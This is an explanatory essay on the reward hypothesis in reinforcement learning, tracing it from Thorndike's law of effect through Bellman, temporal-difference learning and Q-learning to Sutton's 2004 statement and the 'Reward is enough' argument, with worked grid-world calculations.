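# The reward hypothesis, from early reinforcement learning to language model alignment

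## What the reward hypothesis claims

The reward hypothesis is the claim that pursuing any goal amounts to making one number, added up over time, as large as possible on average. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, proposed it in 2004, according to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, a report on a conference session with Sutton. Much of the field takes it for granted, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts it among three dogmas that shape the subject. It has also become more important in practice because developers now train language models to raise a single score.

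Sutton claims that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought ..." maximizing "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where the signal is the reward. Nearly every phrase in that claim leaves something unspecified, but they are easier to examine with the basic concepts of reinforcement learning.

### Agent, environment and return

The agent is whatever makes the decisions, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each time step, the agent observes the state, which is the current situation, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. A deterministic policy assigns exactly one action to each state.

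Most of the theory assumes that the agent and its environment form a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function, a starting state and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history.

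The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of rewards over time. Usually later rewards count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward.

An agent moves on a grid of two rows and three columns. It starts in the bottom left cell, the goal is the bottom right cell, and a puddle fills the cell between them. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it in place. Stepping into the puddle gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives +10 and ends the run, and every other move gives 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

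- Straight through the puddle takes two moves, with rewards −1 and +10. The return is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.
- The dry detour (up, right, right, down) takes four moves, with rewards 0, 0, 0 and +10. The return is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

So the better policy goes through the puddle, but different numbers can reverse that result. If the penalty for the puddle is 2 instead of 1, the wet route is worth 7 and the detour is better. The detour is also better, by 8.57 to 8.50, if the penalty stays at 1 but the discount factor rises to 0.95. The goal "get to the corner soon and try to stay dry" does not settle which route to take until someone supplies the numbers.

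Setting the discount factor γ to either extreme produces odd behavior. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses the example of a corridor where the only reward is for reaching the goal at one end. With γ = 0, the agent considers only the reward from its next step, so only the last step before the goal has any value. With γ = 1, an agent in the middle of the corridor has no reason to hurry, because stepping away from the goal and coming back later is worth as much as walking straight there.

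### The sentence, phrase by phrase

"Goals and purposes" is the vaguest part of the hypothesis, and for Murphy, whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by the phrase. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, define a goal as a preference relation over histories, where a history is a full record of observations and actions. The relation specifies which of any two histories, or gambles between histories, is at least as good as the other. Such a goal does not refer to the environment. A person can, for example, prefer arriving dry to arriving wet without knowing where the puddles are. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, define a task in terms closer to behavior, as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse, or an ordering of trajectories, which are records of the states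 and actions along a run. A reward that expresses one of these need not express another.

"Can be well thought of as" is weaker than "is". According to Andy Matuschak's notes, *Rich Sutton - The Definition of Intelligence*, Sutton took a relaxed view of goals in a 2016 essay. He held that a system has a goal when describing it that way is useful for understanding its behavior, so the goal depends partly on the observer. Bowling and colleagues use a much stricter standard: for every preference relation, there must be a reward and a discount that rank all policies exactly as the preferences do. A single goal that no reward and discount can capture refutes the strict version, but a defender of the relaxed version can reply that reward is still a useful way to think about most goals. Nearly all the formal work adopts the strict version, presumably because it can be proved or disproved.

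The "expected value" is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the puddle reduces the return by 4 a quarter of the time and has no effect otherwise. The wet route then returns either 5 or 9, and its expected return is 8, as before. Only this average counts, not the spread around it. Some such rule is necessary because a ranking of outcomes alone doesn't determine which gambles to prefer. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) give the standard example in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. If we know only that someone prefers x to y and y to z, we can't tell whether that person would take y for certain over a coin toss between x and z.

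Sutton's phrase "cumulative sum" means that the rewards from each step are added together. His sentence does not mention discounting, but without it the sum can be infinite in a run that never ends. A reward of +1 per step forever has no finite total, but with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 the total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Bowling and colleagues interpret the phrase broadly, letting the discount factor vary from one transition to the next, which covers tasks that end, tasks that go on forever, and tasks judged by their long-run average reward. Much of the literature also narrows the phrase by requiring a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, though Sutton's sentence does not require this.

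Bowling and colleagues distinguish two sources for the "received" number. Either the agent can compute the reward from its own observations, or the reward comes from an outside observer, such as the designer, who may see more than the agent does. For example, if the agent in the grid has no moisture sensor and does not know where the puddle is, it cannot compute the penalty, but a designer watching from above can send it. The reward is not a feeling in either case. Taha reports that the session with Sutton separated reward from pleasure and pain, using the example of an athlete who endures painful training for a later achievement.

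Last, the signal is a "scalar", a single number rather than a list. In the grid, that number has to combine two concerns, dryness and speed, and the size of the puddle penalty determines how much delay is worth accepting to stay dry. At γ = 0.9, the detour delays the goal by two steps, which lowers the return by 9 − 7.29 = 1.71. If the penalty is below 1.71, going through the puddle gives the higher return. Bowling and colleagues raise the harder case of a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use.

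### A reading that is trivially true

On one reading, the hypothesis is trivially true, because any deterministic policy, however pointless, is optimal for some reward. Assuming for now that the run never ends, let the reward be +1 whenever the agent takes the action that the policy prescribes and −1 whenever it takes any other. No agent can collect more than +1 per step, and the policy collects exactly that at every step. Departing from it after t steps lowers the discounted return by at least 2γᵗ, and no later reward can make up for the loss. The policy is therefore optimal however the environment responds.

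If runs can end, the recipe needs a small change. Suppose a policy for the grid goes right from the start and right again out of the puddle, but bumps against the left wall in the top left corner. From the start it earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 before the run ends. An agent that disobeys once by going up, and obeys from then on, bumps against the wall forever and earns −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. A reward of 0 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other removes the incentive to prolong the run, since no return can exceed 0. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) contains a similar construction, with −1 for every action that the policy never takes. It also works for random policies. If the policy is deterministic, it is the only optimum, apart from policies that differ from it only in states the agent never reaches. An example of Abel and colleagues implies that such policies have the same return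 from the start under every reward.

The same trick is familiar from arguments about utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature is a perfect maximizer of a utility function that assigns 1 to its doing whatever it does in each situation.

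This settles very little, because whoever writes such a reward must already know the right action in every state. For chess, they would need a table of the best move in every position, and anyone with that table would not need a learning agent. A reward of +1 for a win, by contrast, requires only the ability to recognize checkmate. Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals by behavior on similar grounds, because the agent's computation could then only carry out the policy or restate it in another form.

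The recipe can also misrank policies that are not optimal. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a standard grid that contains a goal and a fire. If the task is defined only by the optimal policy, walking straight into the fire and standing at the start forever count as equal failures, although most people would much prefer an agent that stands still. The puddle grid provides a numerical example. If the puddle's penalty is 2, the dry detour is optimal, and the constructed reward can prescribe that detour along with a move to the right from the puddle cell.

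| Route | Moves | Return under the original reward | Return under the constructed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry detour | 4 | 7.29 | 0 |
| Straight through the puddle | 2 | 7.00 | −1 |
| Up, right, down into the puddle, right | 4 | 5.67 | −0.81 |

The last route is as slow as the detour and also wet, so it has no advantage. The constructed reward still ranks it above the quick route, because it departs from the prescription two steps later than the quick route does. Agents in training are imperfect, as are most trained agents, so the order of the imperfect policies matters in practice. The substantial question is whether some reward reproduces a whole ranking, and the formal work answers it with axioms, conditions that the preferences must satisfy.

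### Four claims that people run together

Sutton's hypothesis is that for any goal, there exists a reward that expresses it. People often associate three other claims with the hypothesis, but each could be false even if the hypothesis is true.

A separate hypothesis is that reward maximization is enough for intelligence. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argues that maximizing reward can drive behavior that shows most or all of the abilities studied in natural and artificial intelligence. Bowling and colleagues distinguish this from the reward hypothesis but see a link. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If that is right and every goal can be expressed as a reward, then solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building AI. But the reward hypothesis alone doesn't show that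 maximizing a reward produces the full range of abilities. The reward in the puddle example expresses its goal, yet an agent can master the task by memorizing five moves, one for each cell except the goal.

The reward hypothesis also does not depend on people being able to find the right reward. Abel and colleagues, who study which tasks a reward can express, treat this as a separate difficulty and call reward "notoriously hard to specify". In household robotics, for example, they say it is hard to assign a meaningful penalty to scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. Murphy describes a soccer-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Such failures reflect the designer's choice of reward and do not count against the hypothesis, because a better reward for soccer plainly exists. Murphy accordingly discusses misspecified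 rewards apart from the hypothesis.

The remaining claim is that a trained agent wants its reward. Reward determines which behavior an algorithm strengthens during training, but the resulting agent need not have reward as its aim. A finished policy for the puddle grid can be a table of those five moves, with no entry that refers to reward. If the designer switches off the reward and stops the training, the agent still walks the same route. A more capable system might come to represent its reward and plan to get more of it, but finding out whether any does requires studying trained systems. Theorems about which goals a reward can express cannot settle the question.

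## From the law of effect to Sutton's hypothesis

The reward hypothesis combines two ideas that developed separately. Psychologists worked out how reward changes an animal's behavior, but in their best-known theories reward strengthens a response and is not a total that the animal tries to increase. Mathematicians working on control had a total to maximize, but most of their methods did not involve learning. Richard Sutton belonged to a small group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst that began to combine the two ideas around 1980.

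### Reward as something that strengthens responses

In the 1890s, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in "puzzle boxes", crates that opened when the cat pulled a loop or pressed a lever. A cat would scratch and push at whatever it could reach until something opened the box, and then it got food. Over repeated trials, the useless movements disappeared and the cat escaped sooner. Thorndike generalized these results in the law of effect, which he set out in 1911. According to the law, when satisfaction follows a response, the connection between the situation and the response strengthens, and the animal becomes more likely to respond the same way when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection, and greater satisfaction or discomfort changes it more.

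The law of effect allows for larger and smaller rewards, but it doesn't define a total reward to maximize. Suppose a box has a loop that opens it at once and a lever that opens it after a minute. If a cat finds the lever first, it gets its food, the connection strengthens, and the cat may keep pressing the lever forever. This isn't a mistake under the law of effect, but it is one for an agent that is supposed to maximize reward. To avoid it, the agent has to try other actions even when its current habit works.

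The word "reinforcement" came into this field with the 1927 English translation of Ivan Pavlov's work on conditioned reflexes. B. F. Skinner then used the law of effect as the basis for an experimental method in which, for example, a rat could press a lever for food. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) describes reinforcement as an event that, in the right relation to a response, tends to make that response more likely in the same situation. This defines a reinforcer by its effect on behavior, so calling food a reinforcer means that lever pressing increased and leaves open whether the rat has a goal.

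Clark Hull, whose theory dominated the 1940s, proposed that food reinforces behavior because a bodily deficit produces a drive such as hunger, eating reduces the drive, and the reduction is the reward. He modeled this on homeostasis, the way a body holds its temperature or blood sugar near a set level. In his theory, an animal with no deficits has nothing left to gain, whereas under Sutton's sum more reward is always better. Hull also held that a neutral stimulus that regularly comes before food acquires some of food's power to reinforce, which psychologists call secondary reinforcement. Reinforcement learning kept this part of his theory.

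### Machines with pleasure, pain and critics

In a 1948 report, Alan Turing described a machine that learns from reward. When the machine has no set action for a configuration, it picks one at random and records the choice tentatively. A pain stimulus cancels all the tentative entries, and a pleasure stimulus makes them permanent. The stimuli have no magnitude, and the machine does not sum them. Turing did little to develop the design, according to Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: Connections, Surprises, Challenges* (2019). In 1954 Marvin Minsky described an analog network that learned by reinforcement, and Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated one on a digital computer.

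Donald Michie's MENACE, from the early 1960s, played tic-tac-toe with matchboxes. Each board position had its own box, filled with beads whose colors stood for the possible moves, and the operator drew a bead at random to choose one. After the game, the operator added beads to the boxes used or removed some, depending on the result. Moves that led to good results therefore became more likely to be chosen again, much as the law of effect describes.

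Few others followed. Farley and Clark had turned to pattern recognition within a year, and so did most research on learning. Barto thinks researchers confused two kinds of feedback and believed they were studying trial and error when they were not. In supervised learning, the program receives the correct output. If it answered 3 and the right answer is 5, it can work out which way to adjust its answer and by how much. A program that learns by trial and error might receive only a score of −2 for its 3, so it has to try 1 and 5 to find out which is better.

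Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff described their 1960 learning rule as trial and error, although it corrected errors against known answers. In 1973 Widrow, Narendra Gupta and Sidhartha Maitra modified the rule to learn from success and failure instead, showed that it could learn to play blackjack, and called the method "learning with a critic" as opposed to a teacher. A critic doesn't need to know the right action. Barto (2019) points out that it doesn't even need to see the actions, since it can judge their effects. For example, someone can tell a graceful movement from a clumsy one without knowing anything about the nerve signals that produced it. This is much of the appeal of reward as a way to state goals.

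Arthur Samuel's checkers program, published in 1959, addressed the problem that the result of a game arrives long after the moves that caused it. Minsky later named this the credit-assignment problem. Samuel's program scored board positions with a weighted combination of features, looked some moves ahead, and adjusted the weights to bring the current position's score closer to the scores of the positions likely to follow. A good position thus acquired a high score before anyone had won. The program measured its progress by its advantage in pieces, a close but imperfect proxy for winning.

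### The sum to be maximized

The total came from elsewhere. In the 1950s Richard Bellman, an applied mathematician, developed dynamic programming for problems in which decisions follow one another and each has a cost or a payoff. His central device is the value of a state, the largest total obtainable from that state onward. If actions have certain results, the values satisfy what is now the Bellman equation:

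v(s) = max over actions of [ r + γ v(s′) ]

Here r is the reward for the action and s′ is the state it leads to. If the outcome is random, the bracketed expression becomes an average over the possible outcomes.

In the puddle grid, with a penalty of 1 and γ = 0.9, the calculation runs backward from the goal. The puddle cell and the top right cell are each one move away, so both have value 10. The top middle cell has value 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the top left cell has value 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. At the start, going right yields −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and going up yields 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. These are the returns of the two routes, but the agent now only has to compare two numbers, one for each sensible first move.

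The method works because the return is a sum. The return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step on, so a long-run aim can be broken into one-step comparisons. An arbitrary judgment on a whole history cannot always be broken up this way. Control engineers therefore had a strong practical reason to use a sum, and they did not need to claim that every goal has this form. They wrote down the cost function for their particular problem and minimized it.

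Dynamic programming in its usual form requires knowing how every action changes every state, and it sweeps through all the states repeatedly. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Barto (2019) estimates that a single sweep would have taken over 1,000 years at the computer speeds of the early 1990s. The calculation also runs backward, which made it look useless for an agent whose experience runs forward. Samuel adjusted earlier scores toward later ones during play, which is the same basic operation, but Barto found no sign in Samuel's or Bellman's publications that either knew of the other's work.

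### Klopf's hedonistic neuron

Harry Klopf, a physiologist who worked for the US Air Force, brought maximization into the study of learning machines. In 1972 he proposed that each neuron is a hedonist that treats excitatory inputs as rewards and inhibitory inputs as punishments. In his account, the neuron changes its connections to get more excitation and less inhibition, so each cell essentially follows its own law of effect.

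Klopf also rejected homeostasis as the main aim of behavior. He held that advanced organisms seek to maximize some internal variable, a condition he named heterostasis, and that keeping things steady is at most a subgoal. A thermostat can also be said to optimize, since it minimizes the gap between the actual and the desired temperature, but Barto points out that a homeostatic system can detect when it has reached its target, whereas a maximizer has to keep exploring. He compares someone looking for a particular website, who can stop on finding it, with someone looking for the best-tasting wine, who can't be sure of having found it until they have tried every wine.

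In *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a Communications of the ACM interview with Sutton and Barto, Sutton recalls finding Klopf's work in the Stanford library and writing to him. Klopf had persuaded the Air Force to fund a project at Amherst to find out whether Klopf's idea was new and worth pursuing, and he suggested that Sutton apply there. Andrew Barto was already on the project as a postdoctoral researcher, and Sutton became Barto's first doctoral student. They read the early history of machine learning and concluded that the idea deserved a try because the field had mostly neglected trial-and-error learning.

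The project tested the idea as a principle for building learning systems. Evidence on the separate question of whether real neurons work this way came much later. In 2018 Vivek Athalye and colleagues monitored groups of neurons in mice and triggered dopamine activity whenever a group produced a chosen pattern. The pattern became more frequent. Barto (2019) thinks this makes Klopf's hypothesis more plausible but grants that the result has other explanations. Reinforcement learning developed without this evidence. Barto writes that all reinforcement learning systems have Klopf's preference for maximizing over equilibrium built in, so the preference is a design choice and not a finding about what animals or people want.

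### The pole balancer of 1983

The best-known early product of the Amherst work was a program by Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson that learned to balance a pole. In the simulation, the pole was hinged to the top of a cart that ran along a short track. The task came from Michie and Roger Chambers, whose program BOXES had learned it in 1968.

Fifty times per simulated second, the program chose whether to push the cart left or right, always with the same force. The designers divided the possible combinations of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed into 162 boxes, and the program could detect only which box the current combination fell into. It had no equations of motion and no examples of correct pushes. Its only feedback was a signal that was −1 when the pole tipped more than 12 degrees or the cart reached the end of the track, and 0 at all other times.

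One part of the program, which later researchers call the actor, kept a number for each box that raised or lowered the chance of pushing right there, and added random noise so that it would try both directions. It also kept a fading record of the boxes it had recently visited and what it had done in them. On failure, it could make those recent choices less likely. Learning this way alone is slow, because a single −1 is the only feedback on hundreds of pushes, most of them harmless, and that feedback becomes rarer as the program improves and fails less often.

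The second part, the adaptive critic, addressed this by learning to predict failure. For each box it kept a prediction p of the discounted failure signal to come, close to 0 for safe boxes and clearly negative for dangerous ones. At every step it computed

r̂ = r + γ p(new box) − p(old box)

and the actor learned from r̂ in place of the raw signal r. The program used γ = 0.95. Suppose the prediction is −0.1 for a box with the pole nearly upright and −0.6 for a box with the pole leaning badly.

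| Event | r | r̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Upright to leaning | 0 | 0.95 × (−0.6) + 0.1 = −0.47 |
| Leaning to upright | 0 | 0.95 × (−0.1) + 0.6 = +0.505 |
| Leaning to failure | −1 | −1 + 0 + 0.6 = −0.4 |

A push that lets the pole lean brings an immediate penalty, long before the pole falls, and a push that corrects the lean brings a reward, even though the external signal is never positive. When the pole does fall, the penalty is smaller than 1 because the critic has partly predicted the failure. The critic uses the same signal, r̂, to correct its own predictions, so they improve as the actor improves.

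Each test run continued until the pole had fallen 100 times or 500,000 steps (nearly three hours of simulated time) had passed. The new program learned to keep the pole up for far longer than BOXES did. The most persuasive part of the result was probably that a designer could state the task with one number, which the program rarely received, and leave the program to construct a useful signal from it.

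But a goal as plain as "keep the pole up" still leaves a choice of reward, so, as in the puddle grid, the words alone don't settle which policy is better. One can also give +1 for each step without failure, add the rewards up without discounting, and end the run at the first fall. If nothing is left to chance, the policy that balances longest is best under both this reward and the discounted failure signal. When chance is involved, the two rewards can rank policies differently. Suppose the pole always falls on step 10 under one policy, and falls on step 1 or step 21 with equal probability under another. The second policy is better by step count, with an average of 10 balanced steps against 9, but the first is better under the discounted failure signal with γ = 0.9, at −0.39 against −0.56.

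### Prediction, Q-learning and dopamine

The quantity r̂ is a temporal-difference error, the difference between the critic's previous prediction and its current one, taking account of any reward received in between. Sutton developed the idea from theories of animal learning, in which a stimulus that predicts reward comes to act as a reward itself. Ian Witten had published a similar rule in 1977, but the Amherst group did not learn of it until 1981. In a 1988 paper, Sutton treated the method separately from control, as a general way to learn predictions, and proved that in some cases the predictions converge to the correct values.

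Chris Watkins joined the method to Bellman's theory in 1989. Watkins's algorithm, Q-learning, keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, an estimate of the best return available after taking that action. After each move, it shifts the estimate a fraction α of the way toward a better informed one:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. If an agent without a map of the puddle grid tries every action often enough and shrinks its learning rate suitably, its estimates will converge to 8 for going right from the start and 7.29 for going up. Bellman's equation gives the same values when the map is known.

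By this point "reward" had changed its meaning. For Skinner, a reinforcer is whatever strengthens behavior, so an animal learns from every reinforcer by definition. In Q-learning, the rewards and the environment determine which policies are best before any learning happens, and an algorithm can succeed or fail at finding one. A reward can express a goal, as Sutton's hypothesis requires, only in this second sense.

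Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon brought the approach wide attention in 1992. It combined temporal-difference learning with a neural network and played more than a million games against itself. It had little built-in knowledge of backgammon but came close to the level of the strongest human players.

Support also came from neuroscience. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz's laboratory recorded from animals' dopamine neurons, which release a chemical involved in the brain's processing of reward. These neurons fired in a burst when a reward came unexpectedly. As the animal learned that a cue came before the reward, the burst moved to the cue and the response to the reward faded.

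A temporal-difference error behaves the same way. With a reward of 1 and no discounting, the error before learning is 1 when the reward arrives, because the animal predicted nothing. After learning, the cue raises the prediction from 0 to 1, so the error is 1 at the cue and 0 at the reward, which is now fully predicted. If the reward doesn't arrive, the error is −1 at the time it was expected, and Schultz's recordings do show firing drop below its normal rate at about that time.

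The match is impressive because Sutton and Barto had worked out temporal-difference learning years before the key experiments. Barto (2019) reports that neuroscientists now almost universally accept that dopamine bursts convey errors in predicting reward. Reviewing Sutton and Barto's textbook in 1999, the neuroscientist Montague took this link, along with TD-Gammon, as a hint that reinforcement learning "might have a lot more yet to say about cognition". The finding is good evidence that brains learn to predict reward by something like this method, but it is weaker support for the reward hypothesis, because a brain could learn this way and still have purposes that no sum of rewards captures.

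### The statement of 2004 and its authorship

Sutton and Barto published *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* in 1998, and the textbook gave the field a common vocabulary. They presented the use of a reward signal to formalize a goal as one of the most distinctive features of reinforcement learning. They recommended it because it had worked in practice, and asked readers in an exercise whether they could think of clear exceptions. They also advised rewarding a chess program for winning and not for capturing pieces, because it might otherwise learn to capture pieces and lose. The designer should use the reward to communicate what to achieve, and put knowledge about how to achieve it elsewhere, such as in the initial policy.

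In 2004 Sutton turned the working assumption, until then a convenient way to set up problems, into a general claim that could be false. He posted it on a web page as a single sentence and invited discussion.

Writers disagree on whom to credit. Bowling and colleagues attribute the hypothesis to Sutton, as does Taha. In a 2021 post, Abel and colleagues, including the computer scientist Michael Littman, call it "Sutton and Littman's reward hypothesis" and cite a 2017 source by Littman alongside Sutton's from 2004. Sutton and Barto later wrote that Littman had suggested the hypothesis to them in a personal communication. This is the strongest evidence, since they had no motive to give away credit that was theirs. They don't say when he suggested it, or whether he supplied the claim, the name or some of the wording. It was probably Littman who suggested the hypothesis and Sutton who published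 the sentence that people quote.

### Where the reward comes from

Sutton's sentence refers to a "received" signal. An engineer usually supplies that signal for a robot, but an animal's signal must come from somewhere else. Littman had worked on this problem long before 2004. In 1991, he and David Ackley simulated a world of creatures that had to find food and avoid predators. Each creature inherited two neural networks. One rated the creature's situation as good or bad and stayed fixed for life. The other chose actions and learned during the creature's life to bring about situations that the first network rated highly. No programmer specified what counted as good. Creatures whose inherited evaluations led them to learn useful behavior left more offspring, and populations that could both evolve and learn did better than populations that could do only one.

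Standard reinforcement learning leaves all this out and takes a reward function as given. Barto regards this as an advantage, since the same theory then applies wherever the reward comes from. He adds that the learning agent should be pictured as the part of an animal that learns from reward, not as the whole animal. Everything else, including the rest of the brain, belongs to the agent's environment. The critic is then inside the skull, and the agent receives its reward from the animal's own nervous system.

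This arrangement also allows rewards to change with the state of the body. Barto describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to run down an alley for food. When the experimenter fed them before a test, they ran more slowly at once, before they could have learned that the food was now less rewarding. If the state includes hunger as well as location, a fixed reward function can assign the same food different rewards.

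Hull's theory had more trouble explaining curiosity. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach one. In 1950 Harry Harlow and colleagues found that rhesus monkeys learned over many hours to open a complicated latch, with no food or other reward. It is hard to defend Hull's theory by saying that exploring became a secondary reinforcer because it had led to food in the past. Children explore very soon after birth, when they have had little chance to learn that connection. Exploration also persists when food doesn't follow it, whereas secondary reinforcers lose their power unless the original reward keeps following them. Psychologists came to call such behavior intrinsically motivated.

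In reinforcement learning, the simple remedy is to put curiosity into the reward. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that the mechanism that serves ordinary goals could also serve curiosity, given a suitable signal. This may not explain anything, because one can always add another term to the reward after seeing the behavior. Robert White had made a similar complaint in 1959 about psychologists who accounted for the behavior of the monkeys and rats by adding a manipulation drive and an exploration drive to Hull's list.

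Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Barto made the question testable in 2009 by separating the reward from a measure of evolutionary fitness. A program searched many candidate reward functions. For each one, simulated agents learned from that reward over a lifetime, in a range of environments, and the researchers scored their fitness. The best reward function is the one whose agents end up fittest, and it need not equal fitness itself.

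The best reward function often differed from the measure of fitness. In one world, fitness depended only on how much of the time the agent was not hungry, but eating did not help while the agent was thirsty. The best reward function therefore took both hunger and thirst into account. Rewarding behavior that helps across many environments, such as exploration, can also produce fitter agents than rewarding eating alone. Barto concludes that intrinsic and extrinsic reward differ in degree, because eating contributes to reproductive success directly, while play contributes less directly and less reliably.

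The extra rewards help because the agents have limited time to learn. An agent with unlimited experience could discover from fitness alone that it should drink before it eats, but one with a short life benefits from a reward that guides it toward this behavior. This is in tension with the textbook's advice to reward only the final goal, although the advice addresses a real danger, since an agent can end up pursuing a badly chosen bonus instead of the goal. "Reward" can therefore refer to two different numbers, one that defines success and another that a limited learner should learn from. Sutton's hypothesis requires only that the first exists, but a designer with limited resources for training may get better results by giving the agent the second.

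## The case that every goal is reward maximization

Sutton has defended the reward hypothesis with informal arguments, mostly in interviews and essays. He also uses it to argue that maximizing reward would be enough for intelligence, and most published critics have disputed this larger claim.

### One body, one choice

In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview by the psychologist Stephen Hanson, Sutton argues that people have one goal, reward, even though they usually say they have several. He gives the example of someone who wants money, a big car, a house and good relationships, but who would have too little left for the house after paying for the car. Sutton says this person is choosing between strategies for getting reward rather than between goals. He admits that a good home life and a good work life can seem incomparable, but says people make such trade-offs all the time and are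 good at it.

An agent has to choose. In the puddle grid, it can go right or up from the start but not both, so it has to trade off staying dry against speed. If γ is 0.9 and it goes through the puddle, it behaves as if the penalty for getting wet were at most 1.71. Refusing to compare the two doesn't avoid the tradeoff, since standing still is also a choice.

Representing choices with a single number requires further assumptions. Suppose someone compares jobs two at a time and always takes the one that is better in more respects.

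| | Pay | Hours | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | best | middle | worst |
| Job B | worst | best | middle |
| Job C | middle | worst | best |

Suppose someone choosing between two jobs takes the one that is better on at least two of pay, hours and location. B beats A on hours and location, C beats B on pay and location, and A beats C on pay and hours. This person can always choose between two jobs, but no set of scores fits the choices, because each job would need a higher score than the one it beats, and the choices form a circle. Sutton could reply that someone who chooses in circles is confused and has no real goal. That is reasonable, but it limits the argument to consistent agents, and the argument then needs a definition of consistency. It would also have to show that a consistent ranking of jobs can be expressed as a sum of rewards over time.

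### Simplicity and generality

Sutton told Hanson that it took him many years to become comfortable with the hypothesis. He thinks people value understanding the world separately from things like food and drink, and he doesn't rule out that reward therefore needs several dimensions. But he loves the simplicity of a single number and intends to keep that as his "null hypothesis" for as long as he can. He answers the complaint that this demeans people by saying that physics also describes them as arrangements of atoms. He adds that simple goals can have complicated results, citing evolution, which is all about reproduction, and a chess program that starts with only checkmate as its goal but learns to judge the safety of its pieces in subtle ways.

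*Reward is enough* argues from generality. Researchers often study narrower problems, such as deterministic environments or goals of one special kind, and the solutions usually don't carry over to other problems. A solution to the general problem would cover all the special cases. The puddle grid is a small example, since Q-learning runs there unchanged if the designer moves the goal or doubles the penalty.

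These are good reasons to build agents around a scalar reward, but they are weaker evidence that every goal fits, because a simple, general format can still leave something out. A null hypothesis is a default that investigators give up when the evidence goes against it, so Sutton's use of the term raises the question of what such evidence would look like.

### From goals to intelligence

The hypothesis would matter less if it were only about notation. McCarthy's definition of intelligence turns it into an argument about how to build AI:

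1. Intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals.
2. For every goal, some reward expresses it.
3. A program that solves reinforcement learning can maximize any reward in any environment, as well as its experience allows.
4. Such a program therefore has the computational part of the ability to achieve any goal, which is what intelligence is.

The word "computational" presumably excludes things like strength and reach, since a robot with longer arms can clear higher shelves without being more intelligent. Sutton told Hanson that a system with a general computational ability to maximize reward is intelligent "almost by definition", and that intelligence comes in degrees, and he considers cats really intelligent.

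The argument depends heavily on its definition of intelligence, and anyone who thinks that intelligence requires consciousness, for example, will reject the first step. The second step is less critical than it looks, because even if no reward expresses certain goals, the program could still achieve all the others, and those might include nearly everything people want from AI. The larger gap is that an agent trained on one particular reward will not necessarily become broadly capable.

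### One reward, many abilities

*Reward is enough* tries to fill that gap, and its main example is a squirrel whose reward is satiation. To keep its hunger low, the squirrel has to recognize good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them and remember where they are. It also needs some social intelligence to protect its hiding places from thieves by bluffing. A kitchen robot whose reward is cleanliness needs similar abilities. Language helps it predict messes from what people say, and social skill helps it persuade young children to make fewer.

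Researchers usually give each of these abilities its own objective. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton propose that the abilities all serve the single objective of maximizing reward, and go through them one at a time.

| Ability | Common separate objective | Why an agent seeking reward would need it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and learning | – | A newborn gazelle must already know to run from a lion, but no agent can be born knowing everything that it might need in both the Arctic and Africa |
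| Perception | Few errors on labeled examples | The cost of failing to spot a crocodile depends on whether the agent is walking or swimming |
| Social intelligence | Equilibrium of a game | Other agents make mistakes that it can exploit |
| Language | Predicting text | Words have effects, such as warning of danger or getting food in a negotiation |
| Generalization | Transfer between separate tasks | A fruit-eating animal may meet a new tree every day |
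| Imitation | Copying a teacher's recorded actions | Others are partly hidden from view, and some of what they do is worth avoiding |
| General intelligence | Success across many goals and environments | One long life already demands foraging, fighting and fleeing |

Silver and colleagues claim that abilities such as identifying objects arise without being rewarded directly, and under many different rewards. This is stronger than the trivial claim that any given behavior is optimal under some reward. A designer could, for example, reward an agent for every object it identifies correctly, and it would learn to identify objects. Their extreme case is a reward of +1 for each round pebble collected. To collect as many as possible, an agent might need to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent tools and perhaps found a corporation.

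The best evidence in "Reward Is Enough" is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Earlier researchers had divided Go into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, and had trouble combining them again. AlphaZero received a reward of 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It found new openings, learned to play safe when ahead, and learned to balance influence against territory, a skill nobody had formalized well. The same algorithm learned different skills in chess and shogi.

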